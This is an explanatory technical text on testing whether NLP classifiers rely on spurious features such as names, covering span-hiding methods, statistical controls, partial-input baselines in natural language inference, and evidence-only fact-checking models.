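Their simplest example has two legitimate features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a target *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂. The spurious feature is *s* = *z*₁ + *az*₂, where *a* is a fixed number. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in this kind of problem.

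Without *s*, the learner has to give *z*₁ a weight of 2, and it gives *z*₂ a weight of 0 because it has never seen *z*₂ vary. With *s*, it can give *z*₁ and *s* a weight of 1 each. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4. Since *s* contains *z*₂, the second model's predictions work out as

$$\hat{y} = z_1 + s = 2z_1 + az_2$$

The model has given *z*₂ a weight of *a* without ever seeing it vary. The correct weight is 2, so the value of *a* determines which model does better:

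| Value of *a* | Error per unit of *z*₂ with *s* | Error per unit of *z*₂ without *s* | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 2 | Without *s* |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | With *s* |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | With *s* |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Without *s* |

The model with the spurious feature does better when *a* is between 0 and 4. More generally, it does better if two conditions hold. The feature must be related to the target in the same direction in the data that training covered and in the data it missed, and its weight in the model must be less than twice the weight that would work best on the missed data. If either condition fails, removing the feature is better or makes no difference.

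Whether removing a spurious feature helps can also vary between groups. With a third legitimate feature, the same spurious feature can give the model exactly the right weight for *z*₂ and a badly wrong weight for *z*₃. Removing it then hurts the groups in which *z*₂ varies most and helps those in which *z*₃ does. Khani and Liang prove that counting how often the spurious feature occurs with each target value isn't enough to determine whether removing it helps, even when the feature and the target are unrelated in both the training and the test data. Balancing a dataset so that every name occurs equally often with every emotion would therefore not guarantee that hiding the names helps.

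A similar pattern appeared in real data. In one experiment, a small neural network judged whether the person in a photo from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures, was wearing lipstick. One version also received a label stating whether the person wore earrings.

| Group | Share of photos | Accuracy with earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
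| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photos | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the label lowered overall accuracy by one point, but the network correctly classified many more of the people who wore only earrings. If the test had included equal numbers from each of the four groups, the same two networks would have averaged 73.3% with the label and 77.6% without it, a gain of about four points instead of a one-point loss.

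The other main experiment used Wikipedia comments that mentioned at least one of 17 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Chinese". A logistic regression trained on 500 comments to detect toxicity was 90.1% accurate with the terms visible and 89.0% accurate when a placeholder replaced them. The overall difference was small, but for comments containing "gay", hiding the terms raised accuracy by 19 points on the non-toxic ones and lowered it by 40 points on the toxic ones. The classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed many insults. Some of the loss in accuracy was unavoidable because certain comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another. Some of the labels were themselves biased, such as a toxic label for "username is gay", and a classifier that can't see the term will be marked wrong on these.

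Khani and Liang also report that removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another, so a classifier might rely more on "White House" once "Trump" is hidden. In their experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Hiding names is therefore likely to have the largest effects with small datasets like the emotion corpora.

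### The news period as a common cause

None of these explanations requires a particular origin for the link between names and labels. A causal graph, in which an arrow leads from each cause to its effect, shows one common origin:

```
              news period
             /           \
            v             v
   name in headline    emotion of headline
                              |
                              v
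                       rest of the wording
```

The hospital closure in the Marlow example was a common cause of this kind. The graph has no arrow from the name to the emotion, because swapping one name for another would not change what the rest of the headline expresses. The graph also implies the independence assumed in the worked example, namely that the name provides no further information about the rest of the wording once the emotion is known.

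With invented figures for Marlow, the pattern might look like this:

| Period | All headlines | Angry | Headlines naming Marlow | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the hospital closure | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Afterwards | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Both periods | 2,000 | 700 (35%) | 110 | 61 (55%) |

Within each period, headlines that name Marlow are exactly as angry as the rest. The link appears only when the periods are combined, because most of her headlines come from the angry one. Statisticians can remove it with the back-door adjustment, which calculates the rate within each period and then weights the periods by their share of all headlines:

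$$\sum_z P(\text{angry} \mid \text{Marlow}, z)\,P(z) = 0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 35\%$$

This equals the overall rate of angry headlines, so her name has no effect of its own.

The period is therefore a confounder in the causal sense. The standard example in *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) is occupation, which may influence both whether people smoke and how long they live. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) applies the same idea to text classifiers, treating gender as a confounder when predicting Twitter users' locations from their tweets. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) uses clinical notes from two institutions and adjusts for the institution, which plays much the same role as the news period.

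A name can be a confounder in this sense if the question is about something else in the text. An example in *CausaLM* (2020) concerns how adjectives affect a classifier's decision. The political figure being discussed influences both the choice of adjectives and the rest of the text, so the figure confounds the effect of the adjectives. Zhu and colleagues also call names the confounding factor in fake news detection, because their causal graph has arrows from the names to both the content and the label. Whether a name is a confounder depends on the question and on the causal assumptions the researcher is willing to defend.

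The loose sense, in which a confounder is any span whose removal raises the score, depends only on the test result. A span can be a confounder in one sense but not the other. If the news period links names to anger and the test headlines come from the same period, there is a common cause, but hiding the names may lower the score. If a classifier has memorised a rare name from three headlines that happened to be angry, hiding the name may raise the score although there is no common cause.

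## How to hide a span and tell a real gain from chance

Anyone who runs the hiding test has to decide what to replace the span with and whether to train a new classifier on the altered texts. Either decision can raise or lower the score, even if the hidden words never misled the classifier.

### What to put in place of the span

In the invented headline "Health Minister Marlow furious over leaked memo", the experiencer is "Health Minister Marlow". There are five main ways to hide it:

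| Replacement | What the classifier reads | What it can still tell about the span |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | furious over leaked memo | Little, unless the grammar shows a gap |
| One placeholder per word | X X X furious over leaked memo | Position, length, and that someone labelled a span |
| A single placeholder | X furious over leaked memo | Position, and that someone labelled a span |
| A type label | [person] furious over leaked memo | Position, type, and that someone labelled a span |
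| Another name | Daniel Price furious over leaked memo | Position and type, plus whatever the new name suggests |

The length of a hidden mention matters because a three-word mention is more likely than a one-word mention to be an official with a title. If officials appear mostly in angry headlines, three X's in a row are weak evidence of anger. Oberländer and colleagues replaced each hidden word with an X, so their classifiers could pick up such patterns. The type of entity can matter too. In relation extraction, for instance, the types of two entities limit how they can be related.

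The presence of a placeholder is itself informative. Annotators marked an experiencer in 3,458 of the 5,000 headlines, and the X's distinguish those headlines from the rest. The risk is greater in a corpus with a "no emotion" class, because annotators have little reason to mark an experiencer in a text where nobody feels anything. A classifier could then recognise that class by the absence of X's. One way to avoid this is to train and test only on texts that contain a labelled span.

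Deleting a span leaves the fewest traces, but it can change what the sentence means. Without "officials", the headline "A couple infuriated officials by landing their helicopter" becomes "A couple infuriated by landing their helicopter", in which the couple are angry. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reduces bias in a language model's reasoning by comparing the model's output for a prompt with and without the sensitive words. It rejects deletion because that alters the syntax, and it rejects swapping in another identity because that adds a new attribute. Instead, it replaces a span of *k* tokens (words or pieces of words) with *k* placeholders, so that everything after the span stays in the same position. That makes sense for comparing two versions of one prompt, but it preserves the span's length, which a newly trained classifier could learn to use.

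A language model may also treat a deletion differently from a placeholder. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can identify text removed from a document. They did poorly, but they did substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps. A model might therefore read "furious over leaked memo" as a complete headline and "X furious over leaked memo" as a damaged one.

Replacing a name with another name keeps the sentence natural. Greve and Sablica (2025), in *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, exchange names, dates and places between passages from different documents. Each name remains equally frequent in the collection but no longer identifies its original document. They prefer to pair passages with similar meanings, since random exchanges can produce odd combinations. In a shortcut test, a single replacement name could itself be associated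 with anger, so it is better to try many names and average the results.

None of these methods can separate a name's misleading associations from its legitimate ones. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This is probably bad news for a struggling retailer, but it may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. When placeholders replace the company and the number, both announcements read the same. Hiding a span can therefore remove a shortcut and useful evidence at once, and the gain in accuracy is the net effect of losing both.

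It is sensible to repeat the test with at least two replacements that leave different traces, such as a single placeholder and swapped names. If the gain appears with only one of them, that replacement is a more likely cause than the removal of the hidden words.

### Retraining or hiding only at test time

The quicker version of the test takes a classifier trained on full texts and hides the span only in the test texts. The slower version, which Oberländer and colleagues used, also hides the span in the training texts and trains a new classifier on them.

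Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate how much this choice can matter. Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), replaces part of every image with a uniform colour and trains a new network on the result. In one experiment they removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

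| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on intact images | 76.68% |
| Trained on intact images, tested with 90% of pixels removed | 0.5% |
| Trained and tested with 90% of pixels removed | 63.53% |

The remaining pixels still contained enough information for 63.53% accuracy. Most of the drop to 0.5% therefore came from giving the original network images unlike any it had seen, and only a small part came from lost information.

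Hiding two words in a 13-word headline is a much milder change, but the same problem exists in text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate it with a model fine-tuned to judge whether single words are positive or negative. Replacing the word with a placeholder gives the model an input that never appeared in its fine-tuning data, so its answer depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Any "importance" calculated by comparing its answers with and without the word partly measures those accidents.

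Hase and colleagues also compared ways of hiding random words from models that had not trained on such input. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on two datasets, one for film-review sentiment and one for logical relations between sentences. The two methods that usually reduced accuracy least were replacing words with the mask token, a placeholder used in the models' pretraining, and changing the attention mask so that the model ignored the words' positions. On the sentiment data, deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. Replacing the words' numerical representations with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. These differences are larger than the three-point gain on the emotion headlines, although these experiments hid between 20% and 80% of the words.

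Unfamiliar input usually lowers the score, which can conceal a real gain, but it can also create a false one. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Blacked-out regions pushed its answers towards "healthy" in general. They measured the same kind of bias in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by replacing words in medical exam questions with a made-up placeholder. If a headline classifier labels too few headlines angry, a placeholder that pushes it towards anger could raise its score, whichever words are replaced. One can check for this by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class with and without the placeholders.

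Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting the model's output scores so that its predictions on altered inputs match its predictions on the originals as closely as possible. This is useful for explaining predictions, but it would be a poor choice here. If the full text led the classifier to a wrong prediction, the correction would push its prediction on the altered text back towards that error and could erase the gain that the test is meant to measure.

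Retraining on the altered inputs avoids testing a model on unfamiliar input, but Hase and colleagues point out that it produces a different model. A gain after retraining shows that the new classifier did better with the remaining text, which is indirect evidence about what the old one had learned. The result also depends on chance in the second training run, which may fail altogether, as RoBERTa's runs without the stimulus probably did.

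Hase and colleagues propose a compromise called counterfactual training, in which the model also trains on a copy of each text with most of its words hidden at random. This improved accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between hiding methods. It lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. One can then hide the span from a single trained model without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input. But because the span is often hidden during training, the model may rely on it less than an ordinary model would, which could weaken the shortcut under investigation.

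Retraining is usually the better first test, because a gain from hiding the span only at test time is harder to interpret. A gain in both tests is stronger evidence than a gain in one.

### When the context gives the name away

A classifier can sometimes work out who or what the hidden words referred to. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) gives the example "Blahblahblah announces release of new iPhone", which is obviously about Apple, so the study also replaced product names.

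Less obvious clues can also reveal what was hidden. Greve and Sablica removed the company's name, its executives' names and its web address from the opening of a 2015 earnings call. The text still mentioned a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Few people would recognise the company from this, but according to Greve and Sablica, many language models can identify it as the chip maker AMD. The event, date and city are enough to identify it only in combination. Wu and colleagues cite similar evidence that models often reconstruct names and dates from the surrounding text.

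A shortcut can survive the hiding of a name if the remaining text still identifies the person. A classifier that associates Marlow with anger may make the same mistake on "X defends hospital closure". The score hardly changes when her name is hidden, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that the classifier had no shortcut. Hooker and colleagues warn of the same limitation in ROAR, where accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone.

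The simplest way to check is to try to recover the hidden words. Greve and Sablica asked two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the company before and after their swaps. For the headlines, one could train a small classifier to guess the hidden name from the rest of the text and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most frequent name. If the classifier does much better, more has to be hidden, such as other mentions of the person, job titles and closely linked places. Hiding more words also removes evidence about the emotion, so it helps to report the score with different amounts of text hidden.

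### Controls for the hiding itself

Hiding any words may raise a score slightly, for instance because a classifier that sees less of each training text memorises less. Researchers can control for this by hiding a random span of the same length in each text, with the same placeholder and training procedure. If the score rises just as much, the gain has nothing to do with the people in the headlines.

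The random span has to match the real one in shape as well as size. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the network. Accuracy was 62% when they removed scattered pixels and 5% when they removed a single rectangle, both chosen at random. Similarly, hiding two isolated words in a headline would be a poor control for hiding a two-word name, because the words in the name are consecutive.

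A random span can also cover the words that matter most. In the emotion headlines, the cue averages 1.6 words and the experiencer 2.0. A random two-word span in a 13-word headline would overlap the cue roughly one time in five. This overlap lowers the control's score, so hiding the name looks better by comparison. The random spans should avoid the cue, or the investigator can add a second control that hides other nouns.

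Oberländer and colleagues also hid the other labelled roles as a further control. This control is less exact because the roles differ in length. In the headlines, targets average 4.9 words and stimuli average 7.3, more than half of a typical headline. Hiding a longer role would be expected to reduce performance more, even if every word were equally informative.

One of their comparisons happens to work almost like a placebo. ElectoralTweets has only 29 labelled experiencers, so its test set of 406 tweets contains about three. Yet marking where experiencers began and ended lowered the bi-LSTM's macro F1 from 25 to 20. This five-point change is almost certainly noise, because fewer than 1% of the texts were altered, and it is larger than the three-point gain from hiding experiencers in the headlines. Both figures are averages over ten training runs.

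The last control tests whether the pattern of placeholders reveals the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this problem in an explanation method where one network selects the important pixels of an image and a second network classifies the image from that selection. When allowed to select only one pixel, the pair recognised handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show which digit it belongs to. The first network had already recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's location, which the second network had learned to decode. Jethani and colleagues add that a classifier retrained on masked images can learn such a code too.

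Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a similar leak without any joint training. They used several methods to mark the important pixels in small photographs, then trained a classifier on the marked shapes alone, with no image content. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. They describe the problem with an equation, in which *C* is the class, *M* the pattern of hidden positions, *x′* the altered input, and *I* the amount of information that one quantity gives about another:

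$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is what a classifier can learn about the class from the altered input. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining content, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the pattern, and the third is what the pattern would add beyond the altered input. An X makes the pattern visible in the text, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all of the pattern's information. Swapped names make the pattern harder to see, so the third term cancels some of the information the pattern leaks.

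Pixel-marking methods use the image to select which pixels to mark, and annotators likewise read the whole headline before they mark a span. Annotators may, for example, mark experiencers more often in angry headlines than in sad ones. To test for this, researchers can replace every visible word with the same neutral token, so that the Marlow headline becomes "X X X W W W W", and train a classifier on the result. If the classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common emotion, the pattern of hidden and visible words carries information about the emotion.

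Oberländer and colleagues come close to this control when they leave only the role visible, because the X's around the span show its position and length. With only the experiencers visible, both models scored 5 on the headlines, but they had probably failed to learn anything, so that score doesn't rule out a leak.

### Errors in the span labels

The test also depends on labels that cover the right words. A span that is too long may include the cue, as "infuriated officials" would have. If the labels miss some mentions of a person, a newly trained classifier can still learn from the ones that remain. A name that appeared ten times may now appear only twice, so it is more likely to seem to predict an emotion by chance.

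Few datasets come with hand-labelled roles, so researchers may want a language model to find the spans. Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025), in *SEER*, tested 14 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on a related task, marking the words that express an emotion in transcribed speech. The score measured word overlap with spans chosen by trained annotators, with a penalty for marking too many or too few spans:

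| | Single sentences | Five-sentence passages |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Average untrained person | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| Best of three untrained people on each text | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The low human scores suggest that the boundaries of such spans are partly a matter of judgement. Newer models may do better, and the benchmark doesn't cover experiencers or targets. Names should be easier to find than expressions of emotion, but many experiencers are phrases such as "officials" or "a couple", and identifying them requires judging whether those people feel anything.

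In the longer passages, models marked emotional words in up to 50% of the neutral sentences. Such errors matter more than random ones because they depend on the label. Suppose a tool marks a span in every emotional sentence and in half of the neutral ones. Every sentence without a placeholder is then neutral, so a classifier can label all of these correctly from the missing placeholder alone. Checking a few hundred spans by hand, separately for each emotion, would show whether the error rates differ.

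### Paired comparisons on a small test set

A 10% test split of the 5,000 headlines contains 500. If a classifier labels 30% of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

or about four points either way. A different random 500 headlines from the same source could easily have given 27% or 33%.

It would be wrong to conclude that a three-point gain is meaningless because it is smaller than four points. Both classifiers label the same headlines, and a headline that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the disagreements count. Let *b* be the number of headlines that only the classifier with the span hidden gets right, and *c* the number that only the full-text classifier gets right. If hiding makes no difference, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and

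$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

should usually lie between −1.96 and 1.96. This is McNemar's test. Oberländer and colleagues don't report disagreements, so the counts below are invented to give accuracy gains of the same size as the bi-LSTM's gains in macro F1:

| | GoodNewsEveryone, experiencer hidden | ECA, stimulus hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test texts | 500 | 256 |
| Right only with the span hidden (*b*) | 60 | 50 |
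| Right only with the full text (*c*) | 45 | 27 |
| Gain in accuracy | 3 points | 9 points |
| *z* | 1.46 | 2.62 |
| *p* | 0.14 | 0.009 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −1 to 7 points | 2 to 16 points |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if hiding has no effect. With these counts, chance alone would produce a difference of three points or more on the headlines about one time in seven. A difference of nine points or more on the ECA test set would be much rarer, even though that set is half as large.

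The number of disagreements matters as much as the gain. If the two classifiers had disagreed on only 25 headlines, 20 to 5, the gain would still have been three points, but *z* would have been 3.0 and *p* about 0.003. Readers can't do this calculation when researchers publish only the two scores.

A non-significant result from 500 headlines is also weak evidence that there is no gain. Suppose hiding the experiencers really adds three points and the classifiers disagree on 21% of headlines, as in the table. A test on 500 headlines would then reach *p* < 0.05 only about 31% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 1,800 test headlines. Cross-validation provides enough by dividing the corpus into ten parts and testing on each part once after training on the other nine, so that all 5,000 headlines count towards the comparison. The ten training sets overlap, so the *p*-value is only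 approximate.

### Fourteen comparisons at once

A 5% threshold allows one false alarm in 20 tests on average. Oberländer and colleagues made 14 comparisons with each model. If none of the roles had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would be

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$$

Half of these false alarms would be losses, so the chance of at least one false gain is about 30%. Comparisons within a corpus also aren't fully independent, because they share the same full-text score. If that score happens to be low, hiding any of the roles will seem to help.

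The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 14 comparisons, the threshold drops from 0.05 to about 0.0036. The correction works whether or not the comparisons are independent. The invented ECA result, with a *p*-value of 0.009, would no longer be significant.

Researchers can use a less strict threshold if they state in advance which comparisons test their hypothesis. If they were interested only in experiencers, they would have three comparisons, one for each corpus with that label, and a threshold of about 0.017. The invented result on headlines, with a *p*-value of 0.14, wouldn't meet even the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Researchers who chose the experiencer after seeing that its score had risen could not justify the smaller correction. They would do better to treat the gain as a hypothesis and test it on new headlines.

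### Why averaging over training runs is not enough

Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of lucky and unlucky training, but all ten classifiers label the same test headlines. If those 500 happen to include many in which a familiar name is misleading, every run will show a gain. Suppose the choice of test headlines gives the gain a standard error of two points, and the gain varies between training runs with a standard deviation of three. With *R* runs, the total standard error is

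$$\sqrt{2^2 + \frac{3^2}{R}}$$

This is 3.6 points for one run, 2.2 for ten and 2.0 for a hundred. Beyond ten runs, adding more barely reduces it, and only more test headlines will help. Many papers report the spread between runs as their error bar, which leaves out the two points that come from the limited number of test headlines. Oberländer and colleagues report only the averages.

Hase and colleagues account for both sources with a bootstrap. Applied to the headlines, it would work as follows:

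1. Draw 500 headlines at random from the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Draw ten of the ten training runs in the same way.
3. Calculate the score with the span hidden and with the full text on this sample, and subtract.
4. Repeat many times (Hase and colleagues use 100,000) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range includes zero, chance remains a reasonable explanation. The method doesn't account for the choice of training texts, so repeating the whole experiment on several random splits is worthwhile.

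The bootstrap also works for macro F1, which McNemar's test doesn't cover. Because of the rare classes, macro F1 needs wider margins than accuracy. Suppose the 500 test headlines fall into eight classes of 150, 120, 80, 60, 40, 25, 15 and 10, and the classifier finds 40% of the headlines in each. The standard error of its accuracy is 2.2 points. For the average recall over the eight classes it is

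$$\frac{1}{8}\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 \left(\frac{1}{150} + \frac{1}{120} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right)} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points, nearly one and a half times as much. The two smallest classes contain 5% of the headlines but account for 60% of the variance. Macro F1 behaves similarly, and the precision of rarely predicted classes adds noise of its own. The *p*-values calculated from accuracy are therefore probably too optimistic for gains in macro F1 of the same size.

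### Reading the scores together

The gain from hiding a span is easier to interpret alongside the accuracy with only that span visible and the accuracy with a random span hidden. The accuracies below are invented for a task in which always giving the most common label scores 25%. In this example, the classifier is retrained in each setting, and there are enough test texts for a five-point difference to be reliable. The scores for the span alone come from held-out texts of the same period as the training data, because the association between span and label may have faded in later texts.

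| Full text | Span hidden | Span only | Random span hidden | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 66 | 40 | 59 | The span predicts the label, and the full-text classifier probably gave it too much weight. This fits a shortcut best, provided that the placeholder pattern alone scores about 25. |
| 60 | 66 | 25 | 59 | A widespread link between the span and the label is unlikely. Memorised rare names or a leaking placeholder could explain the gain. |
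| 60 | 66 | 25 or 40 | 66 | Hiding any words helps, so the gain is not specific to the span. |
| 60 | 54 | 40 | 59 | The span helps on this test set, either as legitimate evidence or as a shortcut that still works there. |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 59 | The classifier ignores the span, or the rest of the text contains the same information. |
| 60 | 60 | 25 | 59 | There is no sign that the span matters. |
| 60 | 25 | 40 | 59 | The classifier trained without the span probably failed to learn, so the comparison has to be rerun. |

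## What each part of the input predicts on its own

If the small network in the opening case had learned that certain people are always angry, their names must have gone with anger in its training headlines. The most direct way to look for such a link is to train a partial-input baseline on the names alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the method in four steps:

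1. Choose the part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test text down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training texts.
4. Test it on the reduced test texts.

A names-only classifier's score needs two comparisons. The first is with the majority-class baseline, the score from always predicting the most common label. If the classifier beats it, the names carry some information about the label. The second is with the same kind of model trained on the full text, which shows how much the rest of the text adds.

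### Judging a pair of sentences from one of them

The method became widely known through natural language inference, the task of deciding how a premise and the hypothesis that comes after it relate. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). Without the premise, the question should be unanswerable.

The best-known dataset for this task is SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Its creators showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports that a simple word-counting classifier, trained on the workers' sentences without the captions, labelled 67% of the test sentences correctly. Always guessing the most common label would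 score 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural network on ten datasets. It beat the majority class on six. Four of the ten show how much the results varied:

| Dataset | Majority class | Hypothesis only | Best result then published |
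|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| SciTail (school science) | 60.0% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| SPR (properties of participants in events) | 65.4% | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| SICK (image and video descriptions) | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

Both groups traced the SNLI scores to giveaway words. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" pointed to entailment, "tall", "first" and "because" to neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. Workers probably used these words because they made the hypotheses quick to write. Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives a true sentence, and adding a reason gives one that could be true. Saying that everyone is asleep contradicts almost any activity, and mentioning a cat contradicted the many captions about dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, because their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Length was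 also a cue, as about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

The high score on SPR has a different explanation. Anyone who knows what the words mean can label hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" without reading the premise. A strong partial-input baseline can therefore reflect ordinary knowledge instead of a flaw in the data. The same applies to experiencers in headlines, where "mourners" predicts sadness because people who mourn are usually sad.

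### Sentences written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, which could remove the crowd workers' habits or replace them with others. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the SNLI workers' instructions and a third of the training captions. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

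| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models repeated phrases far more often than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Its hypotheses also had patterns in common with the workers' hypotheses. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of new human-written ones. Some of the words that predicted the label came directly from the prompt.

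All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may produce more varied sentences. Current classifiers can still learn the artefacts in the original human-written data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) got 61.6% accuracy with a small pretrained model given only the hypotheses, and 89.4% given both sentences. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main cues for contradiction, much as the 2018 papers did.

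Román Jaimes also used a newer language model, GPT-5 mini, to counteract the artefacts. The model rewrote each premise so that the correct label for the same hypothesis changed. Word pairs that had almost always appeared with one label then appeared with it exactly half the time. However, this follows from the design and doesn't rule out new artefacts in the rewritten premises.

### Fact-checkers that never see the claim

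Giveaway words explain how a classifier can do well with half of its input. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) found the odder case of a classifier that did better with half of its input than with all of it. They studied models that take a claim, such as a politician's statement, and evidence from the web, and judge how true the claim is.

The claims and verdicts came from two American fact-checking websites. Snopes supplied 5,069 claims with five labels from "false" to "true", and 64.3% of the claims were labeled "false". PolitiFact supplied 13,581 claims with six labels, none of which covered more than a fifth of the claims. The evidence for each claim was the text snippets from the top ten Google results, with the claim itself as the search query.

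Hansen and colleagues trained three kinds of model, each on the claim, the evidence, or both. The random forest combines many decision trees and saw only word counts. The LSTM was similar to the small network in the emotion experiments. The third was BERT. These are the macro F1 scores when the training and test claims came from the same website:

| Test data | Model | Claim only | Evidence only | Claim and evidence | Gain from hiding the claim |
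|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snopes | Random forest | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 | +0.009 |
| Snopes | LSTM | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.000 |
| Snopes | BERT | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 | +0.008 |
| PolitiFact | Random forest | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 | −0.005 |
| PolitiFact | LSTM | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 | +0.001 |
| PolitiFact | BERT | 0.282 | **0.359** | 0.292 | **+0.067** |

Five of the six differences are less than one point. The exception is BERT on PolitiFact, which scored 0.359 with the evidence alone and 0.292 with the claim added. On Snopes the result also depends on the metric. Adding the claim raised the accuracy of all three models by between 2.5 and 4.6 points. (Even then, none of them was as accurate as a program that always answers "false".)

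The PolitiFact test set has about 2,700 claims, so the choice of test claims is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly seven points. An unlucky training run might explain it, because Hansen and colleagues report only one score per setting. BERT also seems to have had trouble using both inputs together. Its combined score was only one point above its score with the claim alone, and removing the snippets barely lowered it. The combined model had apparently learned to rely mainly on the claim's wording and neglect the snippets, which were more useful. Hiding the claim would then have helped by forcing BERT to use the snippets.

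Hansen and colleagues conclude that such models exploit a signal in the evidence itself rather than learning to reason from evidence to claim. They point out that searches for "the earth is round" and "the earth is flat" could return the same snippets, and a model that never sees the claim must then give both the same verdict. But the snippets still contain traces of the claim. Google selected them because they matched it, so many of them probably repeat part of it or name its subject. An evidence-only model can therefore often infer roughly what the claim was.

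The snippets may even contain the verdict. Hansen and colleagues removed results from the website that published the fact-check, but other sites report on fact-checks too. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) call this leaked evidence in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*. They experimented on Snopes and PolitiFact claims from MultiFC, the collection Hansen and colleagues also used, and found that trained models rely on leaked evidence.

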